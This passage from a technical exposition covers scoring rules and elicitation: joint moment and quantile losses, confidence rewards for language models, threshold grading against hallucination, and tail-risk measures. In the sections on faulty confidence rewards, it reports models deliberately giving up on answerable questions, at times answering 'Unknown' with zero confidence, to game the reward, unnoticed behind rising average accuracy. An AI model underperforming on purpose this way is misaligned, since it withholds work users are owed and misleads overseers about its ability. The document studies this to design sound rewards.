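These slopes must also be the slopes of a single surface. If the report has coordinates x₁ and x₂, differentiating the expected loss by x₁ and then by x₂ must give the same result as differentiating in the opposite order. This condition rules out many weights, and sometimes all useful ones.

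Take two different quantiles. Let w₁₂ be the weight of the second identification function in the slope for x₁, and w₂₁ the weight of the first in the slope for x₂. At the true quantiles, the condition becomes

w₁₂ f(x₂) = w₂₁ f(x₁),

where f is the probability density. Two beliefs can have the same quantiles but different densities there, while the weights depend only on the quantiles. The equation can hold for all such beliefs only if both weights are zero. Under smoothness conditions and for a varied enough class of beliefs, every joint loss for several quantiles is therefore a sum of separate losses for each. Fissler and Ziegel proved the same for different expectiles other than the mean.

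Means allow more freedom. The identification function for a mean changes at the same rate whatever the belief, so the condition only requires w₁₂ = w₂₁. The joint losses for several means are Bregman losses built from a convex function of several variables, and they can include interactions. For example,

(a − Y)² + (b − Y²)² − (a − Y)(b − Y²)

elicits the mean and the mean square. After relabelling b as v + a², it elicits the mean and the variance, and Frongillo and Kash use it to show that their theorem doesn't produce every loss for that pair.

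For a quantile paired with expected shortfall, the parts of the loss cannot be separated. Fissler and Ziegel later corrected one of their conditions for these losses. *Supplement to "Erratum: Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle"* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2019) gives a loss that meets the original conditions but favours a false report when the designer allows only certain pairs of values. Their result for a quantile and expected shortfall still holds when the designer allows every pair of values that a belief could have.

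### Checking a report and rewarding it

The nth *central moment* of a belief is the mean of (Y − m)ⁿ, where m is the mean of Y, so the second is the variance. Dividing the third by the variance to the power 1.5 gives the *skewness*, which is positive when a distribution has a long upper tail. Dividing the fourth by the square of the variance gives the *kurtosis*, which is high when rare extreme outcomes contribute much of the variance. The repair has a skewness of 1.9 and a kurtosis of 4.7, compared with 0 and 3 for any normal distribution.

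Suppose a forecaster reports a mean m and an nth central moment c. An auditor with many outcomes Y from the same distribution can check both reports, because the averages of Y − m and (Y − m)ⁿ − c should both be close to zero. These two checks are enough however large n is, but Frongillo and Kash conjectured in 2015 that eliciting the nth central moment takes n reported numbers.

In *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation* (October 2026), Jia proved, with help from OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT, that the nth central moment has an elicitation complexity of exactly n. Skewness needs 3 numbers and kurtosis needs 4. A report of n numbers is enough because a model can give the means of Y, Y², and so on up to Yⁿ, each scored with squared error, and these means determine the nth central moment. The hard part was proving that no shorter identifiable report works.

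Osband's principle shows what goes wrong with the most natural short report, the mean m and the third central moment c. The identification functions are m − Y and c − (Y − m)³. Write the slopes of the expected loss as

slope in m = A·E[m − Y] + B·E[c − (Y − m)³],

slope in c = C·E[m − Y] + D·E[c − (Y − m)³],

where A, B, C and D depend only on the report. At the truth, differentiating the slope in m by c gives B, and differentiating the slope in c by m gives C + 3D × variance. These must be equal:

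B = C + 3D × variance.

Beliefs can have the same mean and third central moment but different variances. For example, every symmetric belief with a mean of 0 has a third central moment of 0, whatever its variance. A, B, C and D are the same for all beliefs that share a mean and third central moment, so D must be zero and B must equal C. The expected loss then has no curvature in c at the truth. If B were not zero, changing m and c together in the right proportion would lower the loss below its value at the truth, so B and C must both be zero. The slope in c is then zero everywhere, so the model can report any third central moment without affecting its expected loss.

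The same calculation does not rule out eliciting the variance together with the mean. Replacing the cube with a square changes the last term to 2D × E[Y − m], which is zero when m is the true mean. That leaves B = C, which many losses satisfy.

An auditor's two equations only have to hold when the report is true, but a reward must also assign a value to every false report, and its slopes must form a single surface that is highest at the true report.

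This argument excludes only one pair of numbers and assumes a smooth loss. Jia's theorem excludes every identifiable report with fewer than n numbers, including reports that look nothing like moments, and doesn't require smoothness. The case n = 3 illustrates the idea of the proof. The means of Y, Y² and Y³ determine a belief over four outcomes, so each such belief is a point in three-dimensional space. Suppose a report of two numbers determined the third central moment.

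- The report imposes two linear equations on the belief, so the beliefs that share a report form at least a line segment.
- The third central moment is constant along each segment. Mixing beliefs with different means would make it vary as a cubic, so the mean must be constant too.
- With the mean fixed at m, the third central moment is E[Y³] − 3mE[Y²] + 2m³. For it to stay constant, E[Y³] must rise by 3m whenever E[Y²] rises by 1. The segments therefore tilt by different amounts at different means.
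- The Bayes risk of the loss is a single concave surface over all the beliefs, and it is straight along each segment. Jia shows that such a surface would have to contain segments with the same tilt over a whole range of means, which contradicts the previous step.

The hardest part of the proof is establishing the last step without assuming that the loss or the report varies smoothly. For larger n, the same conflict arises in more dimensions.

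The theorem applies to arbitrarily small regions of beliefs, provided that all n moments can vary within them, so knowing roughly what the model believes doesn't reduce how many numbers are needed. If the mean is known exactly, one number is enough, because the nth central moment is then the mean of a known function of the outcome.

Jia's result assumes that the loss uses one outcome per report and has a unique best report. It also needs some restriction on the reports, because digit encoding would otherwise get around the bounds. Jia proves the same bounds for reports that are not identifiable if the loss and the best report vary smoothly, or if the loss belongs to a broad class of formulas that includes piecewise polynomials. In 2008, Lambert, Pennock and Shoham instead required each coordinate to be continuous and elicitable alone. They showed that skewness then needs three coordinates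 and kurtosis needs three or four. Jia does not claim to settle whether kurtosis needs three or four under their restriction.

The theorem's limit applies when a model states its belief about a single case and a designer can use only the outcome of that case to reward it. To get an honest report of the kurtosis, the designer then has to elicit at least four numbers, even if only the kurtosis is useful. The theorem does not limit how much data or memory it takes to estimate a central moment, and an analyst with a large sample can compute the kurtosis directly and report only that number.

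## Answers with a stated confidence

A reward can elicit a model's best answer together with the probability that it is right, but not that probability alone. A designer only needs to know whether the answer was correct to compute the reward. However, some rewards that elicit honest confidence also let a model score higher by answering wrongly on purpose, and models trained on them have learned to give up on questions they could have answered.

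### Why a confidence needs an answer beside it

The *modal mass* of a belief is the probability of the most likely outcome, which is the honest confidence in one's best answer. If a question has two possible answers, A and B, a belief that gives A 70% and a belief that gives B 70% both have a modal mass of 0.7, but an even mixture of the two has a modal mass of 0.5. The set of beliefs with modal mass 0.7 is therefore not convex, so by Osband's condition no reward elicits the modal mass alone. In practice, if a model reports only "70%" and the right answer turns out to be A, nobody can tell whether the model favoured A or B.

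Having the model report its answer along with its confidence solves the problem. Frongillo and Kash show that these two reports are enough for any number of possible answers. Under Lambert, Pennock and Shoham's stricter rule, a question with n possible answers would need n − 1 numbers, as many as it takes to specify the whole distribution.

### The RLCR reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

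c − (q − c)².

The first term pays for being right, and the second is the Brier loss of the stated confidence.

The theorem on joint rewards in the previous section leads to the same formula. Let the payoff of an answer be c, so that the expected payoff is the chance of being right, and choose g(q) = q². The joint reward g(q) + g′(q)(c − q) is then

q² + 2q(c − q) = 2qc − q².

Since c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, and expanding the RLCR reward also gives 2qc − q². A right answer therefore earns 2q − q², and a wrong answer loses q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

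2qp − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence is q = p, which earns p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be correct.

In the earlier repair example, answering 0 with the honest confidence of 45% earns about 0.20 on average. Answering 10 with the honest confidence of 40% earns 0.16. Answering 0 with 90% confidence earns nothing on average, because the overstatement lowers the average reward by as much as the honest report would have earned.

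To train models to reason, developers usually use the first term alone, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then p whatever confidence the model states, so the reward doesn't favor stating an honest one.

### How a proper score can pay for wrong answers

Without the term for correctness, the RLCR reward would be useless for training a model to answer questions, because a model could get the highest possible score by writing gibberish with a confidence of 0. Such a model is perfectly calibrated and earns 0 under the Brier score alone. A model that gives an answer with probability p of being correct, and honestly reports p as its confidence, earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 when p is 0.3. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier projects had trained models on a proper score alone, which allowed this strategy.

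Paying for correctness does not solve the problem if the calibration term is too large. Suppose a designer doubles the Brier term, so the reward is c − 2(q − c)². For any given answer, the honest confidence is still best, but it now earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

When the chance p of being right is 0.3, an honest attempt earns an average reward of −0.12, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, earns 0. The honest attempt earns more on average only if p is above 0.5.

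The log score has the same fault. If a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), the highest expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is −0.31 at p = 0.3 and is positive only when p is above about 0.648.

| Reward | Right answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Best attainable | At p = 0.3 | Giving up pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | p | 0.30 | never |
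| Brier score only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −p(1 − p) | −0.21 | if p < 1 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | p² | 0.09 | never |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | p(2p − 1) | −0.12 | if p < 0.5 |
| Correctness and log score | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | −0.31 | if p < 0.648 |

A model gets the most reward on each question by either trying as hard as possible or giving up completely. It could also give up only some of the time. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, it could write that answer half the time and gibberish otherwise, and state a confidence of 30%. This can't earn more than the better of the two extremes, because the best attainable reward is a convex function of p in every row of the table, and a convex function on a range is highest at one of the ends.

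Giving the log score less weight reduces the problem. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, giving up yields a higher expected reward only when the best answer has less than about a 1.3% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite reward for correctness entirely removes the incentive to give up, because the log score is unbounded. Limiting the stated confidence does remove it, and at this weight the confidence has to stay between 1/203 and 202/203.

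### Which confidence rewards are sound

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, characterised all the smooth rewards that are free of this fault. Let R(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and W(q) the reward for a wrong one. They ask for three properties:

- As confidence increases, R never falls and W never rises.
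- An honest confidence always earns at least as much as any other.
- The best attainable reward never falls as the chance of being right increases.

We call a reward with these properties *sound* (their term is "weakly non-hackable confidence"). They prove that a reward is sound exactly when R′(q)/(q − 1) = W′(q)/q for every q, this common value h(q) is never positive, and R is no smaller than W as q approaches 0.

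These conditions become simpler when written in terms of the best attainable reward, g(q) = qR(q) + (1 − q)W(q). Its slope is

g′(q) = R(q) − W(q) + qR′(q) + (1 − q)W′(q).

The first condition makes the last two terms cancel, which leaves g′ = R − W. Differentiating again gives

g″(q) = R′(q) − W′(q) = (q − 1)h(q) − q·h(q) = −h(q).

The second condition therefore means g is convex. The third means g does not slope downwards at 0. Since the slope of a convex function never falls, g is non-decreasing everywhere. A smooth reward that elicits honest confidence is sound exactly when g is convex and non-decreasing.

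Conversely, any smooth function g of this kind yields a sound reward that gives g(q) + (1 − q)g′(q) for a right answer and g(q) − q·g′(q) for a wrong one. This is the joint reward from the previous section. If g is strictly convex, the honest confidence is the only best report. The correctness reward has g(p) = p, a straight line, so it is sound but elicits no confidence.

If the Brier term has weight k, then g(p) = p − kp(1 − p), with a slope of 1 − k at p = 0. The reward is therefore sound only if k is at most 1. RLCR uses this maximum, k = 1, which gives g(p) = p². The slope of p² at 0 is zero, so RLCR gives little reward for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the best attainable reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under the correctness reward, each improvement adds 0.1. A designer can reduce this difference by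 giving correctness more weight, which keeps the reward sound.

Models often state confidence in whole percentages, so they may not be able to report p exactly. Tan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best report is then the allowed value just below or just above p.

### What happened when researchers trained on RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to guess. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions about trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

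They measured *expected calibration error* by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence. They took the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, then averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
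| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The model trained for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, about what it would have if it claimed near certainty about every answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that model, because the researchers asked it to state a confidence only at the test, not during training.

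A model that is right 62% of the time could be calibrated by saying "62%" every time, so the researchers also measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. The result was 0.50 for the correctness reward, no better than chance, and 0.69 for RLCR. The RLCR model's confidence gave some information about whether individual answers were right, but it was far from reliable for detecting errors.

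After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.26 with the correctness reward and 0.10 with RLCR, and accuracy was 72.9% and 72.7%. On other subjects, the error was 0.49 with the correctness reward and 0.25 with RLCR, and accuracy was 52.5% and 50.9%. Fine-tuning on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR reduced the error further, to 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 on the other subjects, but accuracy on the other subjects fell to 43.8%.

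The theorem gives no guarantee for kinds of question that never appeared in training. The improvement on such questions is an experimental finding, and after training on HotpotQA, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on other datasets was still large, at about 21 percentage points.

The RLCR model also wrote a short analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before it stated a confidence. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not this analysis. The RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, and the error of the model trained for correctness fell only to 0.34 when they asked it to write one.

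The researchers also tested whether the model's confidences were consistent with each other. RLCR rewards an honest confidence in whichever answer the model gives, so the confidences in different answers to the same question should add up to at most 1 if only one can be right. The researchers sampled several answers per question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. The totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions. Even so, weighting each sampled answer's vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote.

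### What happened when researchers trained on faulty rewards

Tan and colleagues trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several sound and faulty rewards. They used a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath. The table shows accuracy after training, with the HotpotQA results split by difficulty.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
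|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the reward was the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. Under the two rewards that combined correctness with too heavy a calibration term, the model gave up more often on hard HotpotQA questions than on easy ones. With a doubled Brier term, it answered about a sixth fewer easy questions correctly than with the correctness reward, and fewer than half as many hard ones. Combining correctness with the log score reduced accuracy more, as expected from that score's higher cut-off of 0.648. By the end of training, the model sometimes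 answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Tan and colleagues point out that it could be hard to notice a model giving up selectively, because overall accuracy may still rise during training. A developer who saw only the average would not know that the model had stopped trying on hard questions.

The results fit the theory less closely on mathematics. With the doubled Brier term, giving up should earn more reward than trying on many of the hard BigMath problems, yet accuracy hardly changed. On DeepMath, the model gave up on everything, including easy problems. One possible reason is that a model that cannot tell easy problems from hard ones must treat them all the same way. If it would be right 45% of the time and stated that confidence on every problem, its average reward would be −0.045 for trying and 0 for giving up. On BigMath, where the model solved about 95% of easy problems and 75%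 of medium ones, trying would earn more on average. On HotpotQA, missing paragraphs would help the model tell which questions to abandon. Tan and colleagues leave for future work the question of when models learn to give up.

The log score with a weight of 0.19 caused no visible giving up, and accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 53.3%. Most sound rewards also kept accuracy close to that of the correctness reward. The clearest exception reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. Since this reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, something else in the training must have caused the drop.

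### Leaning towards over- or underconfidence

Sound rewards agree about the best report but differ in how much they penalise other reports. If the honest confidence is p, stating q instead costs

g(p) − g(q) − g′(q)(p − q),

the gap at p between g and its tangent at q. Under RLCR this is (q − p)², so overstating costs the same as understating. If g curves more sharply at high confidence, overstating costs more, and if it curves more sharply at low confidence, understating costs more.

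The exception on DeepMath was a reward of the first kind, which Tan and colleagues call the *Brier-log hybrid*. For a stated confidence q, it gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 70% lowers its expected reward by 0.13, and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Another of their rewards penalizes underconfidence more, lowering the expected reward by 0.018 at 90% and 0.024 at 50%.

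The differences between these rewards matter only when training stops short of the optimum, because the honest report is best under all of them. In the experiments, rewards that penalised understatement more tended to leave models more overconfident. Training on correctness alone, which penalises neither error, left them the most overconfident. The main exception was a Qwen3 model on DeepMath, which often failed to write its answers in the required format. A developer who knows which error would do more harm can use this pattern to choose among sound rewards.

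### Grading with a threshold

Another way to discourage guessing is to let a model abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe a grade of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected grade for answering is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

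which is positive exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects to gain 0.2 by answering, while one with a 70% chance expects to lose 0.2. Giving t points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive.

Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and do not penalise errors, so the threshold is 0 and guessing is always worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why language models keep making confident false statements. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

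They propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. They tested this on four frontier models from 2025 with a simple method for reducing errors, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. With no stated penalty, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so ranking models by accuracy would discourage its use. With stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9, it improved every model's score. At a penalty of 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the method, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 and would have scored higher by never answering.

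A threshold grade elicits only whether p is above or below t. Averaging over thresholds elicits p itself. Suppose a grader draws t at random between 0 and 1 after the model has stated its confidence q. If q is below t, the grader treats the answer as an abstention, worth 0. Otherwise a right answer earns 2(1 − t) and a wrong one loses 2t. For every t, it pays to have the answer count exactly when p is above t, so the model should state q = p. Averaging over t gives

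right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q²,

wrong answer: −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q².

The RLCR reward is a weighted average of the threshold grades of Kalai and colleagues. The weight on threshold t is 2(1 − t), so high thresholds count less. Weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier-log hybrid instead.

Tan and colleagues prove that every sound reward is a weighted average of threshold grades, plus one fixed amount for right answers and another for wrong ones, where the amount for right answers is at least as large. The doubled Brier reward violates this last condition. It equals twice the RLCR reward, minus one point if the answer is right, so at low confidence a right answer scores less than a wrong one.

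A model trained to abstain below a fixed confidence threshold suits users whose stakes match that threshold, but a model that states its confidence lets each user choose their own. Someone who would lose three times as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one can ignore answers given with less than 75% confidence, while someone looking for ideas can read a guess given with 20% confidence. Tan and colleagues leave open whether, when information is missing, a model should say "not enough information" with full confidence, or speculate with confidence near 0 and point out what is missing.

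### Several answers with probabilities

A doctor may want several possible diagnoses with a probability for each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR to lists of K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss of the K confidences. With an honest confidence, an answer with a chance p of being right contributes

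p − p(1 − p)/K

to the expected reward. This increases with p, so the best list consists of the K most likely answers. The requirement that the answers differ is essential, because otherwise the model would do best by repeating its most likely answer.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to list three answers in each of three tasks. For comparison, they took three separate samples from a model trained on single-answer RLCR. In each cell, the first figure is for separate samples and the second is for lists.

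| Task | Right answers per set | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 1,782 → 622 |
| Short programs | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 518 → 251 |

Lists contained more right answers than separate samples and required less than half as much text, because separate samples repeat much of the same reasoning. For lists, the accuracy of one answer means the accuracy of the first answer. In diagnosis, that answer was right less often than a single answer. The reward ignores the order of the list, so it doesn't encourage models to put the best answer first, although they generally treated the first answer as the most likely.

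The confidences were well calibrated for diagnosis, where the calibration error of the first answer was 0.01, but poorly calibrated for HotpotQA, where it was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single answers. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time. This tendency lowers the reward. For example, if each of three answers has a 9% chance of being right, stating 33% for each instead of 9% lowers the reward by about 0.06 on average. Puri and colleagues found that the model did not explore enough during training to overcome this tendency.

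### Recalibrating confidence without knowing the right answers

All the rewards so far require someone to check whether the answer was right. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can sometimes improve a model's stated confidences without these checks, by comparing them with those of a weaker model known to be well calibrated.

In one example, a strong model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of all cases and a 70% chance in the other half. A weaker, calibrated model always gives a 50% chance, so half of the investments double, but the strong model's forecasts average only 40%. The smallest adjustment that removes this conflict, measured by squared distance, raises the strong model's forecasts to 20% and 80%. This lowers its average Brier loss by exactly 0.01, whatever the true rates in the two groups are, as long as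 they average 50%.

The general method finds every adjustment of the strong model's reports that is compatible with the weaker model being calibrated, and picks the one closest to the original reports. Kong and colleagues call two forecasters *mutually calibrated* if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. For forecasts of whole distributions, they prove that a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when the two are not mutually calibrated. They extend the method to pairs of an answer and a confidence by using the negative of the RLCR reward as the loss.

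The method suits language models because training them to follow instructions often improves their answers but makes them overconfident. Kong and colleagues used the pretrained version of each model to recalibrate the instruction-trained version. The table shows the calibration error on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The last column gives the error for *temperature scaling*, which uses questions with known answers to fit one number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme.

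| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-trained | Recalibrated without answers | Temperature scaling with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

Accuracy stayed almost the same, and two of the three models had a lower calibration error than with temperature scaling. The method worked less well for Llama, whose pretrained version often had low confidence and so provided less useful information. Once the method has learned the adjustments, it no longer needs the weaker model.

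The guaranteed improvement depends on the weaker model's calibration. It shrinks if that model is slightly miscalibrated, and it can disappear. Agreement between the two models is not evidence that either is right. If both assign 70% confidence to every answer, they are mutually calibrated and the method changes nothing, even if half of the answers are wrong. Someone still needs a reason to trust the weaker model, such as its results on a small set of questions with known answers. The computation also grows with the number of different reports the models can give, so applying the method directly to open-ended questions may not be feasible.

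## Tail risk

Someone who has to prepare for disasters cares more about the worst outcomes in a model's forecast than about the average one. A reward can elicit a high quantile of a loss on its own, and it can elicit the average loss in the worst 5% of cases if the model also reports the 95% quantile. But no reward for reporting a finite set of numbers can elicit how quickly the probability of a loss shrinks as the loss grows, and even scores for whole distributions barely depend on it.

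### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

When outcomes are costs, the *value-at-risk* at level p is the p-quantile of the cost. The *expected shortfall* at level p is the average cost in the worst 1 − p of cases. (Many papers count profits as positive instead, so their bad tail is the lower one.)

Take the repair that costs 0 with probability 0.45, 10 with probability 0.40 and 100 with probability 0.15. At the 80% level, the value-at-risk is 10. The worst 20% of cases consist of the 15% that cost 100 and another 5% that cost 10, so the expected shortfall is

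(0.15 × 100 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.20 = 77.5.

If the worst repair cost 1,000 instead of 100, the value-at-risk would still be 10, but the expected shortfall would rise to 752.5.

Adding up the value-at-risk of separate losses can also understate the total risk. Suppose a firm has two machines, each with an independent 4% chance of a breakdown that costs 100. The 95% value-at-risk of each machine is 0. But the chance that at least one breaks down is 7.8%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100. The expected shortfall is 80 for each machine and 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

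Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999 that the measured risk of a combination should never exceed the sum of the measured risks of its parts. They called a measure *coherent* if it meets this condition and three simpler ones: higher costs never lower the risk, doubling every cost doubles it, and adding a fixed cost raises it by that amount. Expected shortfall is coherent, but value-at-risk is not. By 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, was considering switching from value-at-risk to expected shortfall.

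### Why expected shortfall needs a second number

Expected shortfall fails Osband's test. Consider the average cost in the worst half of cases under two beliefs:

- The cost is certainly 10. The average in the worst half is 10.
- The cost is 20 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. Half of the worst half costs 20 and the rest costs 0, so the average is again 10.

An even mixture of the two beliefs gives a loss of 20 with probability 0.125, 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.375. The worst half of cases is made up of the 12.5% with a loss of 20 and another 37.5% with a loss of 10, so its average loss is (2.5 + 3.75)/0.5 = 12.5. The two beliefs have the same expected shortfall but their mixture has a different one, so no reward elicits expected shortfall alone. Weber found in 2006 that the level sets of expected shortfall are not convex.

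The repair uses the theorem that a reward can elicit a best report together with its Bayes risk. Suppose someone sets aside an amount v for a cost y, and every unit by which the money falls short costs them 1/(1 − p) units. Their total loss is

L(v, y) = v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − p).

L is the pinball loss at level p divided by 1 − p, plus the outcome y. Adding y doesn't change which report is best, so the best v is still the p-quantile. At that v, the second term of L averages to the mean excess over v in the worst 1 − p of cases. Adding v gives the mean of y in those cases, so the lowest expected value of L is the expected shortfall.

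For the repair at the 80% level, each unit of shortage costs 5. The expected loss is 95 for setting aside nothing, 77.5 for setting aside 10, and 100 for setting aside 100. The best amount is the value-at-risk, 10, and its expected loss is the expected shortfall, 77.5.

### The loss for the pair

Let the model report v for the value-at-risk and e for the expected shortfall. With costs as positive numbers, the losses that Fissler and Ziegel found for this pair are

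S(v, e, y) = (1{y ≤ v} − p)g(v) + 1{y > v}g(y) + φ′(e)(e − L(v, y)) − φ(e).

The terms with g form a quantile loss, and the terms with φ elicit the Bayes risk. The formula elicits the pair if g is increasing or constant, φ is strictly convex and strictly decreasing, and every belief has a finite mean and a unique p-quantile. Under smoothness conditions, every loss for the pair has this form.

The result disproves a conjecture by Frongillo and Kash. They had proposed that a feature that cannot be elicited alone can be elicited as part of a group only if the group is a relabelling of features that can each be elicited alone. The mean and variance, for example, are a relabelling of the mean of the outcome and the mean of its square. Value-at-risk and expected shortfall can be elicited together but are not such a relabelling. The result also contradicts a claim in Osband's thesis that any loss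 for a group containing a quantile splits into one loss for the quantile and another for the rest. In the loss for this pair, φ′(e) multiplies L, which contains v, so the two reports cannot be scored separately.

If expected shortfall is always positive, the designer can choose g = 0 and φ(e) = −log e. Apart from a constant, the loss is then

log e + L(v, y)/e.

| Reported value-at-risk | Reported expected shortfall | Expected loss |
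|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.5 (honest) | 5.35 |
| 10 | 40 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 150 | 5.53 |
| 0 | 95 | 5.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.61 |

The last two rows pair a wrong value-at-risk with the best expected shortfall to report alongside it. A model that reports the wrong value-at-risk therefore cannot recover the lost reward by adjusting its expected shortfall.

An honest report incurs a loss of 4.48 if the repair costs 0 or 10, and 10.29 if it costs 100. Changing the unit from dollars to cents adds the same constant to the loss of every report, so it doesn't affect comparisons between reports. Not every loss for the pair has this property.

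### Coherent and robust alternatives

A reward can elicit an expectile with a single reported number. Ziegel proved that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution, expectiles at levels of 0.5 and above are the only ones that are both coherent and elicitable. For the two machines, the 0.9-expectile is about 27 for each and 44 for the pair. A bank that wants both coherence and a single report therefore has to use an expectile, which is hard to explain to its managers.

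*Spectral risk measures* are weighted averages of expected shortfalls at different levels. Ziegel's theorem also shows that the mean is the only one that is elicitable on its own. If the average uses finitely many levels, however, a reward can elicit it together with the quantile at each level. For an average of the 90% and 99% expected shortfalls, for example, the model reports three numbers: the average and the two quantiles.

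Coherent risk measures are also not robust. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo showed in 2010 that a few bad data points can ruin an estimate of any of them. As a compromise they proposed *range value-at-risk*, the average of the quantiles between two levels. The average between the 90% and 99% quantiles, for example, ignores the worst 1% of cases, however bad they are. This makes the estimate stable, but it would be a poor choice for anyone worried about catastrophes.

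Range value-at-risk is not elicitable alone, but Fissler and Ziegel (2019), in *Elicitability of Range Value at Risk*, proved that it is elicitable together with the quantiles at its two ends. For levels p and q it equals

[(1 − p) × shortfall at p − (1 − q) × shortfall at q] / (q − p).

For the repair, the range measure between 80% and 90% is (0.2 × 77.5 − 0.1 × 100)/0.1 = 55. Each shortfall is a Bayes risk, so the range measure comes from a difference between two Bayes risks, which leaves much less freedom in choosing a loss. Essentially no loss for the three numbers simply rescales when the units change, so a ranking of forecasters could depend on whether they work in dollars or thousands of dollars.

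### Building new tail measures

Expected shortfall is the mean of the worst cases, and the mean is elicitable. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, asked whether the same works for other features of the worst cases. Let S*(x, y) be a loss that elicits some feature of a whole distribution. They proved that if S* increases with the outcome y for every report x, the loss

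1{y > v}S*(x, y) + (1{y ≤ v} − p)S*(x, v)

elicits the p-quantile v together with that feature of the worst 1 − p of cases.

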